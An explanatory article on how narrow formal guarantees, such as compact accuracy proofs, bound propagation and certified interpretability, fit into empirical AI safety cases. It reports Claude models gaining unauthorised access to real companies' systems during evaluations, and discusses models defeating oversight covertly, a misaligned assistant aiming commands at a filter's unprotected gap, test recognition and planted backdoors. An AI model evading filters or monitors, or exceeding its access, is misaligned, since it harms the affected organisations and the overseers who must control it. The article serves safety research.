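# Narrow formal guarantees inside empirical AI alignment arguments

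## Safety cases, empirical alignment claims and formal guarantees

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of finding out whether they do. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training process tunes the weights until the network's outputs score well on examples. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how a large network will behave in a new situation. When developers call a model aligned, they are relying on tests, observation and judgement.

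Some narrower statements can be proved. Researchers can prove that a small network stays within limits on every input of a certain form, that a few training examples cannot have changed a model by more than a stated amount, or that a training run used the data its developer declared. Each of these is a formal guarantee, a statement proved from stated assumptions. None of them establishes that a model is aligned, and their value depends on the larger argument that uses them, which for AI is increasingly a safety case.

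### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the older practice of approving a product because it met a list of design rules. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

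*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most later writing on the subject takes its definitions from these two papers, although Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that the AI versions have dropped much of the original discipline.

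Every safety case has a top-level claim. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an imaginary model with a trillion weights, the claim is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument breaks this claim into subclaims that together imply it. Evidence is any observable fact that supports a subclaim, such as a test result, a survey of experts, or a record of how the company made a decision. Buhl and colleagues list formal proofs as possible evidence, but note that safety cases rarely establish their claims with certainty. The assumptions are the conditions under which the case holds. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

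A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the subclaims imply the claim above them and whether the evidence supports the subclaims. Even a flawless proof can support a subclaim that contributes little to the top-level claim.

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. The model may be too weak to do serious harm (inability), controls around it may prevent it from doing so (control), or other AI systems that people have reason to trust may judge it safe (deference). Alignment falls under the fourth category, trustworthiness, in which the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended and so will not. This is hard to show because conditions after release may differ from those during testing (distribution shift), and because a model may go badly wrong on inputs so rare that testers never encounter them, though millions of users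 eventually will.

### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Real alignment arguments of this sort are recent. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had never prepared a complete one and knew of none from any other developer. It then published a pilot for its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which drew on capability evaluations, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. By the following summer, the pilot had grown into Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose misalignment argument has eight numbered claims. They address the concern that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

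Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it has already observed from severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It rates the expected harm from observed misalignment as low (Claim 2) and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent any catastrophic consequences (Claim 5). Unnoticed misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular circumstances. Anthropic also rates the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low (Claim 4) and relies on the same safeguards against it. It considers pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3). That judgement is important because the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could contain such misalignment (Claim 6). The remaining claims cover dangers that the threat model might have left out (Claim 7) and deliberately engineered misalignment (Claim 8).

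Four pieces of evidence support Claim 3. First, earlier Claude models gave no sign of severe pervasive misalignment. Second, staff have deliberately trained misaligned models, and this experience makes them think such misalignment is somewhat unlikely to arise by accident. Third, they examined the training processes behind the new models and judged those somewhat unlikely to have produced it. Fourth, an alignment assessment of the finished models did not find it. These supports are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence depends on Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat the company's oversight without leaving traces. If a model did have that ability, neither a clean assessment nor its predecessors' clean record would mean much.

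All of this is empirical, as was the earlier case for Claude Opus 4.6. That case drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability work (attempts to decode a network's internal computations), monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, according to *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR's later review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

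The evidence behind an empirical safety argument can change quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which were found in August to contain a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. In September, on releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low "rather than very low", and gave the incidents as the reason. An empirical argument should be revised in this way when new evidence appears, but its conclusion then depends on whether the right transcripts were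 searched.

Clymer and colleagues considered resting the whole argument that a model is trustworthy on a formal proof. They rated such "formal certification" strong in principle but weak in practice, because existing proofs about neural networks covered only simple settings and they knew of no formal property that would make a complete trustworthiness argument on its own. A complete proof is out of reach because nobody can define mathematically what it means for a model to do no serious harm in an open world. Without any proofs, however, the case rests entirely on tests that a capable model might recognise as tests and on records that people might misread or falsify. Some researchers therefore look for parts of the case that could be proved, while others doubt that the effort is worthwhile.

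### Three kinds of formal guarantee

The specification of a guarantee is the precise statement that the proof establishes. For example, a proof that a program blocks every command on a list does not show that the list includes every dangerous command. A method of certifying statements must also be sound, meaning that it never certifies a false statement, or does so only with a known small probability. Researchers achieve soundness in quite different ways, and a reader has to know which one the safety case relies on.

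A *deductive proof about fixed weights* is the closest to ordinary mathematics. Once the developer freezes the weights after training, the network is a fixed function *f*, and one can try to prove that *f*(*x*) has some property for every input *x* in a given set. For example, if a unit in the network computes 2*a* − 3*b* from two inputs, each between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −3 and 2. One line of algebra proves this for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. The result is certain unless there is a mistake in the proof or in the program that checks it. But each layer of a network feeds the next, and the bounds usually loosen at every step, so for a large model the final bound tends to be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful.

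A *probabilistic bound on a randomised procedure* allows a small chance of error, with a proved upper limit. Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs at random from a fixed source, runs the model on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p* or more, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 3,000 inputs and a failure rate of one in a thousand. A tester whose rule is to certify a failure rate below one in a thousand after 3,000 clean results therefore has at most about a 5 per cent chance of certifying a model whose true rate is one in a thousand or higher. This figure is the error rate of the rule, not the probability that a particular certified model is bad, which also depends on how common bad models are. The bound covers only inputs from the source the tester sampled, so it doesn't reduce the problem of distribution shift. Differential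 privacy, a property of certain training procedures, uses randomness in the training itself. The developer adds noise so that changing one training record can alter the probability of any result only within a proved limit.

*Cryptographic soundness* protects against a cheat, such as a developer who wants to pass off one training run as another. The basic tool is the commitment, a short fingerprint of a file that lets anyone detect later changes by computing the fingerprint again. Some different files must share a fingerprint, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but such pairs are hard to find. With a well-designed 256-bit fingerprint, the best general method needs around 2¹²⁸ attempts to find one, far beyond any existing computer. The guarantee is therefore that a cheat with limited computing power has a negligible chance of producing a false certificate, even though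 false certificates exist. Mathematicians have not proved that the underlying problems are hard. They infer it from long failure to solve them, and a cleverer attack could prove them wrong.

### The bridging premise, and an imagined release

Even when the method is sound, a further statement, the bridging premise, has to connect the proved result to the top-level claim. This premise is unproved and usually empirical. Clymer and colleagues expected the weakest point of a formal argument to be here, in ensuring that the assumptions hold in the real world. The incidents of 2026 illustrate how a bridging premise can fail. According to Anthropic, the instructions in those evaluations told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the test machines were online. If someone had proved beforehand that a model on an isolated machine could not reach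 any outside system, the proof would still have been valid, but it would have protected nobody because the machines were not isolated.

An invented example shows where such premises sit in a whole argument. A company wants to release a coding assistant that runs commands on its customers' computers. It has fine-tuned the assistant, that is, trained an existing model further, on 100,000 examples from outside contractors. A second, much smaller network acts as a filter: it reads each command and either lets it run or holds it for a person to approve. The company's argument looks like this:

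- Top-level claim: in its first year with business customers, the assistant will not cause serious harm through misaligned behaviour.
  - Behavioural tests, an outside audit and records from a trial release revealed no dangerous tendencies. (Empirical.)
  - Of all possible commands in a certain fixed format that would alter an audit log, the filter holds at least 99 per cent. (Deductive proof about the filter's weights.)
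  - Replacing any ten of the 100,000 examples could at most have doubled the probability of any given outcome of the fine-tuning. (Probabilistic bound.)
  - The assistant's weights are the result of running the declared training program on the declared data. (Cryptographic soundness.)

The claim rests mainly on the empirical branch, and the three proved branches alone would give almost no reason to believe it.

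The bridging premise for the filter is that the commands that matter in practice have the fixed format and do not cluster in the unprotected 1 per cent. This may be roughly true of careless errors. But a misaligned assistant looking for a way past the filter would deliberately use commands in that 1 per cent, so the premise is weakest in the situation that the safety case is about. The company also has to assume that the assistant can reach the log only through commands that the filter reads.

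The bound on training influence matters if a contractor has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. One premise is that no attacker controlled more than ten examples, which depends on how the company bought and checked its data. The other is an estimate of how likely clean data would have been to produce a backdoored model. Under the theorem, ten planted examples can at most double that probability, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, or from 40 per cent to 80. The theorem does not supply the starting probability, so the company has to estimate it from tests and past experience, as it would without the theorem.

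Of these guarantees, the training record is the furthest from establishing alignment. Its bridging premise is that the declared program, run on the declared data, produces an aligned model, which is nearly the original question. The record can be accurate even if the training run went wrong. An accurate record does rule out secret substitution of the data or the weights, which would bear on a claim like Anthropic's eighth, about deliberately engineered misalignment. It also supports the bound on training influence, which holds only if the company added the random noise that the theorem requires. The record can be evidence that it did, provided it also covers how the company generated its random numbers.

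## Proving accuracy bounds for a whole network: compact proofs

The filter in the imagined release came with a proof that it holds at least 99 per cent of the log-altering commands in a fixed format. Researchers can already prove accuracy bounds like this for whole networks, but only for very small ones that do simple arithmetic. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

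Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for a network's algorithm in its weights and usually support their explanations with experiments. Gross and colleagues turned an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy, and tried to make the proof take far less computation to check than running the network on every input. They call such a proof compact.

### The theorem and the program

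Let *M* be a network and *D* a source of inputs *x*, each with a correct label *l*. A scoring function *f* compares the network's output with the label. To measure accuracy, *f* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem has the form

E[*f*(*l*, *M*(*x*))] ≥ *b*,

where E is the average over *D*. With this choice of *f*, the network's accuracy is at least *b*.

The proof uses a program, *C*, and a mathematical argument, *Q*. *C* takes the network's weights and returns the number *b*. *Q* shows that, for any network of the given design, the number *C* returns is never higher than the true average score. The researchers write *Q* only once. To certify a particular network, they run *C* on its weights, and the record of that run together with *Q* is the proof. Since *Q* is much shorter than even a list of the weights, the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations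 *C* performs.

The researchers use their explanation of the network to design *C*, but *Q* does not assume that the explanation is right. If they have misunderstood the network, *C* still returns a true bound, though probably a very low one.

*C* can run the network on every input and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. *C* can also return 0 without reading the weights, which is valid and instant but uninformative. The aim is to find programs between these extremes that need little computation and still return a high number.

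### Pessimal ablation

A program that uses little compute has to skip part of the network's computation and allow for whatever it skipped. Ablation, a standard experiment in interpretability, looks similar. Researchers overwrite the parts of a network that their explanation treats as unimportant, using zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check that the network still performs well. If it does, that is evidence for the explanation but not a proof, because the parts' real values might hurt performance in ways that the replacements do not.

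Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts of the network the values that would hurt performance most, a method they call pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it must also give it with the real ones.

Suppose a network answers correctly whenever 10 + *u* + *v* is positive, where the explanation accounts for the 10 but not for *u* and *v*. If *C* can establish with little computation that *u* and *v* each lie between −3 and 3, the sum is at least 4 and the answer is right. If it can only establish a range of −6 to 6, the sum could be as low as −2, so *C* must count the input as a failure. If *u* and *v* never actually fall below −1, the resulting accuracy bound is still true but lower than it could have been.

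### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task they call Max-of-4, in which the network receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They wanted a brute-force proof for comparison, and four was the longest sequence for which one was feasible.

They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Each network is nearly the smallest possible transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one layer and one attention head. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions in a sequence. Here, the head gives each of the four numbers an attention score, and the exponentials of the scores set the weights. The weighted average largely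 determines the network's answer. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The weights implement a simple algorithm. A number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size, and rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number one below it. For the sequence 50, 47, 12, 3, about 98 per cent of the attention falls on the 50. Attending to a number then raises the output for that number, which is how the head copies. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which are the maximum in only around 0.01 per cent of sequences.

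The rest of the network contributes little to the output. Deleting the part of the attention score that depends on the order of the numbers left the average accuracy practically unchanged. A direct path, by which the last number influences the output without passing through the attention head, also has little effect. Pessimal ablation has to cover these small parts.

### Cutting down the cases

The weighted average allows the first reduction in the number of checks. Smaller numbers can move the output away from the right answer, but a mixture of them cannot move it further than repeated copies of whichever one is worst. *C* therefore needs to examine only sequences made of the largest number, the last number (which is treated separately because the network produces its answer at the last position) and copies of one other number. For example, 50, 47, 12, 3 is certified if the network is right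 on every sequence made from 50, 3 and copies of 47, and on every one made from 50, 3 and copies of 12. The same checks also apply to many other inputs. *C* assumes the worst order instead of trying each one, which leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers. The researchers call the result the cubic proof.

To run in less than cubic time, *C* has to avoid listing even those combinations. Attention falls off so steeply that once the other numbers are a few steps below the maximum, it hardly matters which numbers they are, and *C* can treat them all as the worst of the group. The necessary gap is usually between one and five steps. *C* counts any sequence with a smaller gap as a failure, and these make up about 6.9 per cent of all sequences. Finding the right gaps may take a long search, but the search is not part of the proof, because *C* only has to check that the gaps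 work.

The sub-cubic proofs must also bound sums of quantities that vary together. Suppose *C* needs the smallest possible value of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*). Finding the two minimums separately takes little compute, but it lets *y* take one value in *f* and another in *g*. If *f* is roughly *y*, *g* is roughly −*y*, and *y* runs from 0 to 63, the true sum is always near 0, while the separate minimums add up to about −63. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before finding the minimums, so that the large parts cancel. Without that step, their main sub-cubic bound drops from 0.70 to 0.35.

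They built 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.70 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 0.32 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations by another factor of sixteen lowers the bound by a further 25 points.

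The cubic proof becomes more valuable as inputs get longer. Brute force is infeasible for networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, because it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. Their cubic proof gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4 per cent for these networks in under two minutes.

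Strictly speaking, Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for an idealised version of each network, because *Q* treats numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. They left the rounding errors to future work, expecting existing techniques to handle them.

### How small errors become vacuous bounds

The steep losses in the table's last rows share a cause, which Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to the whole approach. It is easiest to see in the attention scores.

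The network computes a 64-by-64 table of scores by multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers score higher", accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Gross and colleagues separated the strongest patterns from the rest of each matrix and calculated their effect exactly. The remainder looked like random noise, and *C* had to bound how much it could raise one number's score relative to another's.

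In the network studied most closely, the true size of the noise was 1.85. Calculating this required multiplying out the four noise matrices, a computationally heavy step that a compact proof should avoid. Increasing a number by one changes the score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is about a quarter as large as that change and does no harm.

The bounds that took less compute were much looser. Using only the maximum stretching effect of each of the four matrices gave a limit of 43, or about six steps. With that much possible noise, *C* could not rule out that the network attends more to 45 than to 50. Using a measure of matrix size that takes even less compute gave a limit of 2,732. This is several times the entire difference in score between 0 and 63, which makes the bound useless even though the network hasn't changed.

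This happens because, when the network multiplies the matrices, the noise in one mostly fails to line up with the noise in the next, and positive and negative contributions cancel. A bound based only on the size of each matrix must allow for the case in which everything lines up perfectly. Gross and colleagues found a rule that lowered the bound to 5.7 without multiplying out all four matrices, but its fastest version gave 97.

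They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the noise does not line up. If so, better interpretability would not help, because there would be nothing further to understand. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case, as the Alignment Research Center does, but this means giving up proof. AI systems that write proofs could take over designing *C* and *Q*, but they could not find a short argument where none exists.

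### Using the bound to grade an explanation

Because a poor explanation leads to a poor bound, the bound can also be used to test the explanation. Gross and colleagues saw signs of this among their 151 networks. The more strongly the "larger numbers score higher" pattern dominated a network's attention scores, the better the bound from a given proof strategy tended to be.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which the Max-of-4 networks lacked. An MLP layer is a row of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Language models contain many such layers. The networks in this study add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but had checked the relation only by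 trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Here φ runs from −π to π, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, *c* is a candidate answer, and *k* is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Each of the layer's 512 units in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve.

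This allows the error to be bounded with little computation. After the researchers set aside a part they could calculate separately, the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. A rectangle's height can therefore differ from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where the two meet. Adding up these maximum differences over the units gives one bound that covers all inputs. The bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, where 1 would be vacuous. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bounds overstated them more than tenfold. The bounds also cover only how well the layer approximates the integral, not the accuracy of the network.

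Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account, then converted it and one of the earlier accounts, the "coset" explanation, into programs that prove accuracy bounds.

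Each program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. If the new explanation holds, the idealised network is so symmetric that one run is enough to determine its behaviour on every input. Wu and colleagues also required the program to return a true bound whatever explanation it receives, so nobody can get a good grade by supplying an explanation that just asserts high accuracy.

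Across 100 networks, the new explanation gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, about three times faster than brute force. For most of the others it gave no useful bound. The coset explanation gave a vacuous bound every time. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks on which their own explanation had failed, they found that many did work differently. The usual experiments had been less discriminating, giving results similar to the earlier ones even on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true. But a low bound is weak evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may have been poorly converted into a program.

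In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science. They thought compact proofs were promising because they account for many of the qualities of a good explanation. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.) Using compact proofs to test explanations could matter to safety cases before the bounds do. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 drew partly on interpretability, and reviewers would have more reason to trust an explanation that had passed this test. So far, the test works only on networks far smaller than any that needs a safety case.

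### Towards automatic proofs for language models

Each of these proofs required experts to study one task and design a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) outlines a procedure that could in principle produce a proof for any model. It relies on a crosscoder, a second network trained to approximately reconstruct the numbers each layer of a model computes, using one list of features for all layers, with only a few features active at a time.

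The proof then follows the reconstruction error through the model. If ε is the largest possible error after a given layer, then

ε(this layer) ≤ *K* × ε(previous layer) + δ.

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and δ is the error the layer adds, partly because features interact in ways the crosscoder's description leaves out. The result is a bound on how far the model's final output can be from the reconstructed output, which is easy to score.

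The formula also shows why depth is a problem. In a hypothetical model with 20 layers, each of which can magnify a difference by at most a factor of 3, an initial error of 0.001 leads to a final bound of about 3.5 million, even if no layer adds any new error. Even if the real error shrank at every layer, the formula would give the same bound. The bound compounds as it did for the Max-of-4 networks, but over many more steps.

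The researchers tested the procedure mainly on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for single MLP layers but none for the full model. They could handle attention only partially and had not yet worked out how to handle layer normalisation, a rescaling step that occurs throughout the model. Their goal was also more modest than that of the Max-of-4 work, because they sought to prove good performance on a particular dataset rather than on every possible input.

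In one experiment, they changed the explanation to suit the proof by penalising the crosscoder during training whenever several features contributed to the same unit. The strongest feature's average share of a unit's input rose from 30 to 80 per cent, while the reconstruction error grew by about 20 per cent. They also tried their measure of interaction on a model with a planted backdoor. The trigger words and some of the malicious output scored unusually high, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This is a promising warning sign, but it is empirical evidence and doesn't prove anything about the model.

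Work on other certificates is at a similar stage. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how to certify that interpretable stand-ins match a model near a given input, but only one layer at a time.

### What would have to be proved for alignment

The cubic proof guarantees that a typical Max-of-4 network is right on at least 95.3 per cent of inputs, so it allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers. This may be acceptable for inputs chosen at random, but an adversary could choose only inputs that the network gets wrong.

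For a language model, an average over all possible inputs would be meaningless anyway, because nearly all strings of words are gibberish and only a tiny share are prompts that people write. A model could behave well on 99.9999 per cent of all strings and still behave badly on every prompt it is ever given.

If the goal is only to estimate average accuracy, testing also takes less work and is more precise. Ten thousand random inputs would estimate an accuracy of 0.9992 to within about 0.0006, with 95 per cent confidence. Gross and colleagues estimated accuracy by sampling when their inputs became too long for brute force. A compact proof is worth the extra work only if it provides something that sampling cannot.

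It can do so because *C* identifies groups of inputs on which the network is always right. Gross and colleagues point out that this allows a bound on the network's performance for any distribution of valid inputs, including one chosen by an adversary, although the bound will be poor if the likely inputs fall outside the certified groups. A company could let a network act alone on certified inputs and send all others to a slower check. Distribution shift would then be less of a threat, since a program could detect inputs outside the certified groups.

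A safety case would need this stronger kind of statement. Suppose that a model takes a billion actions a year and that each is equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' sketch limits the yearly probability of catastrophe to one in ten million, so the probability per action must be below about one in 10¹⁶. A method whose bound is loose by almost five percentage points cannot prove an average failure rate that low. It would have to prove that the bad outcome never happens within some large region of inputs.

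The scoring function is a harder problem. For Max-of-4, "the largest of the four numbers" completely defines success. The theorem template accepts any formally defined score, but serious harm cannot be defined formally. A trained classifier could serve as the score instead, and the theorem would then be about how often the model's output passes the classifier. The proof would have to cover both networks, and the bridging premise would be that the classifier recognises harm, including harm that a capable model has disguised.

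A narrower specification does not need the classifier. For the imagined coding assistant, the specification might be that no input without a valid approval code leads to a command that alters the audit log. This would cover hidden triggers that no tester had thought of. But a few lines of ordinary software outside the model could enforce the same rule by rejecting any such command that arrives without a code, and they would be far easier to verify than a network. Many properties precise enough to prove about a model's output are also precise enough to enforce this way.

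Proofs about the network itself would be more useful for properties that nobody can check by looking at one output. One such property is that the assistant's decision to alter the log never depends on whether its surroundings look like a test. For a fixed list of cues, such as machine names and dates, the formal version is that swapping one cue for another never changes whether the assistant issues a log-altering command. Removing the cues would be no substitute if the assistant needs them for its work. A proof would address the worry about models that recognise tests. Its bridging premise would be that the list includes the cues the model actually uses, which researchers would still have to establish by experiment.

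## Local certificates and estimates without proof

Compact proofs cover every possible input, but so far they work only for very small networks. Researchers have to compromise to reason mathematically about larger ones. Some prove statements only about inputs close to one chosen input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still covers the full range of inputs, but without proof. It calculates estimates from a network's weights, which may be wrong.

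### Bound propagation

Take a network that receives one number, *x*, and has two units. The first computes 3*x*, the second computes 2*x*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first unit minus the second. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that the output is positive whenever *x* is within 0.1 of 1.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one step at a time. Here *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the first unit's value is between 2.7 and 3.3 and the second's is between 1.8 and 2.2. The output is at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

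Now let *x* be anywhere within 0.3 of 1. The first unit can be as low as 2.1 and the second as high as 2.6, so the lower bound drops to −0.5 and the proof fails. But the output equals *x*, which is never below 0.7. The bound is too low because the method uses a different value of *x* for each unit, as with the separate minimums in the Max-of-4 proofs.

Better verifiers track formulas instead of ranges, so that 3*x* − 2*x* cancels to *x*. They still lose precision at units that could be either on or off. When a unit's input *z* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the verifier encloses the unit's bent activation function between two straight lines, such as 0 below and (*z* + 1)/2 above. The gap between the lines loosens every later bound.

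When certification fails, the property may be false, or the bounds may just be too loose to prove it. To get an idea of which, researchers search the neighbourhood for a counterexample. The share of cases in which they find none is an upper limit on the share that any sound method could certify.

### Two attention heads with the same published role

Verifiers usually certify a network's output, for example that a classifier keeps its answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies a step inside the network, showing that an attention head keeps giving most of its attention to the same word.

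The method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds put a head's attention to three words at 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But the first and third words together get at least 0.7, so the second can get at most 0.3, and the first must get the most.

Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, as duplicate-token heads. When a name appears for the second time, such a head attends to its first appearance. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name. The model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, and they let every number vary by up to 0.0005. They proved that head 0.10 kept its main target under all such changes in all 60 sentences. For head 0.1, they could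 prove this for only one sentence.

Loose bounds probably don't explain the difference. Across GPT-2's first-layer heads, at twice that perturbation, the method certified 70.2 per cent of cases and the search found 72.7 per cent stable, so the bounds were nearly tight. But Zhang and colleagues overstate when they call the gap invisible to ordinary inspection, because with no perturbation, head 0.10 behaved as labelled in all 60 sentences and head 0.1 in only 36.

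An attention head can also be stable without being important. In a toy model with 1,218 weights, the head with the steadier attention was idle, and the output depended on the head whose attention changed with the input. Over 20 training runs, using the certificates to choose which head to remove left the model with 84.5 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5 per cent for a standard rule.

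The larger limitation is the size of the neighbourhood. At a perturbation of 0.002, neither GPT-2 head passed on any sentence. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. The neighbourhood therefore contains no other sentence, and the certificate doesn't cover a rephrased prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tested a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, using a much smaller model, BERT-tiny. Of two heads that had passed in the small neighbourhood, one kept its main target in 43 to 57 per cent of cases in this larger region, and the other in 0 to 57 per cent.

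### What "certified" means in deeper layers

The first-layer results are proofs. Beyond the first layer, bound propagation becomes too loose, so Zhang and colleagues approximate all the earlier layers by a straight-line formula around the original input *x*₀:

*f*(*x*₀ + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*₀) + *J*δ,

where δ is the perturbation and *J* is the table of slopes at *x*₀. The error depends on how much the slopes change within the neighbourhood. A proof needs the largest change anywhere in it, which they could not calculate tightly. They measured the change at 30 sampled points, took the largest value and enlarged it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, depending on the model.

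This method certified 41.1 per cent of cases in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. The search found no counterexample in 90.9 per cent. About half the cases therefore have neither a certificate nor a counterexample, and nobody knows whether the attention is stable in them. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

The 41.1 per cent probably should not be called certified. The largest of 30 sampled values cannot exceed the true maximum, and it may be far below it in a space with thousands of dimensions. Doubling the sampled value might cover the difference, but there is no proof that it does. The result is not a probabilistic bound either, because there is no proved limit on how often the method errs.

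Zhang and colleagues call the estimate "empirically sound" because their search never contradicted a certificate in 450 trials. However, they had calibrated the safety factor against borderline cases from the same kind of search, so the trials are not an independent check. They also point out that a fully proved error bound exists and was always larger than the sampled one. That doesn't show that the sampled value is larger than the true error, as the certificates require. In their test on a small model, the proved bound was at least 75 times the sampled one, and using it would presumably eliminate many of the certificates.

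The comparison of the two GPT-2 heads does not depend on any of this. In a safety case, the deeper results belong with the empirical evidence, as careful tests of stability.

### Certifying circuits and stand-ins

Interpretability researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test the claim by ablating the rest of the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They give a verifier the whole network and a copy in which only the circuit is active, and ask it to prove that

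‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ δ

for every input *z* in a region, where δ is now the permitted difference. A second guarantee lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region could produce. It does for a circuit roughly what pessimal ablation does for a compact proof.

To find a small circuit, a program removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if the circuit still passes the test. The result can still contain unnecessary components. If two components cancel each other, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues define stricter kinds of minimality that exclude such pairs, but these circuits take more computation to find. On standard image-recognition networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network under very small perturbations, while theirs came with proofs that they matched.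 They did not test language models.

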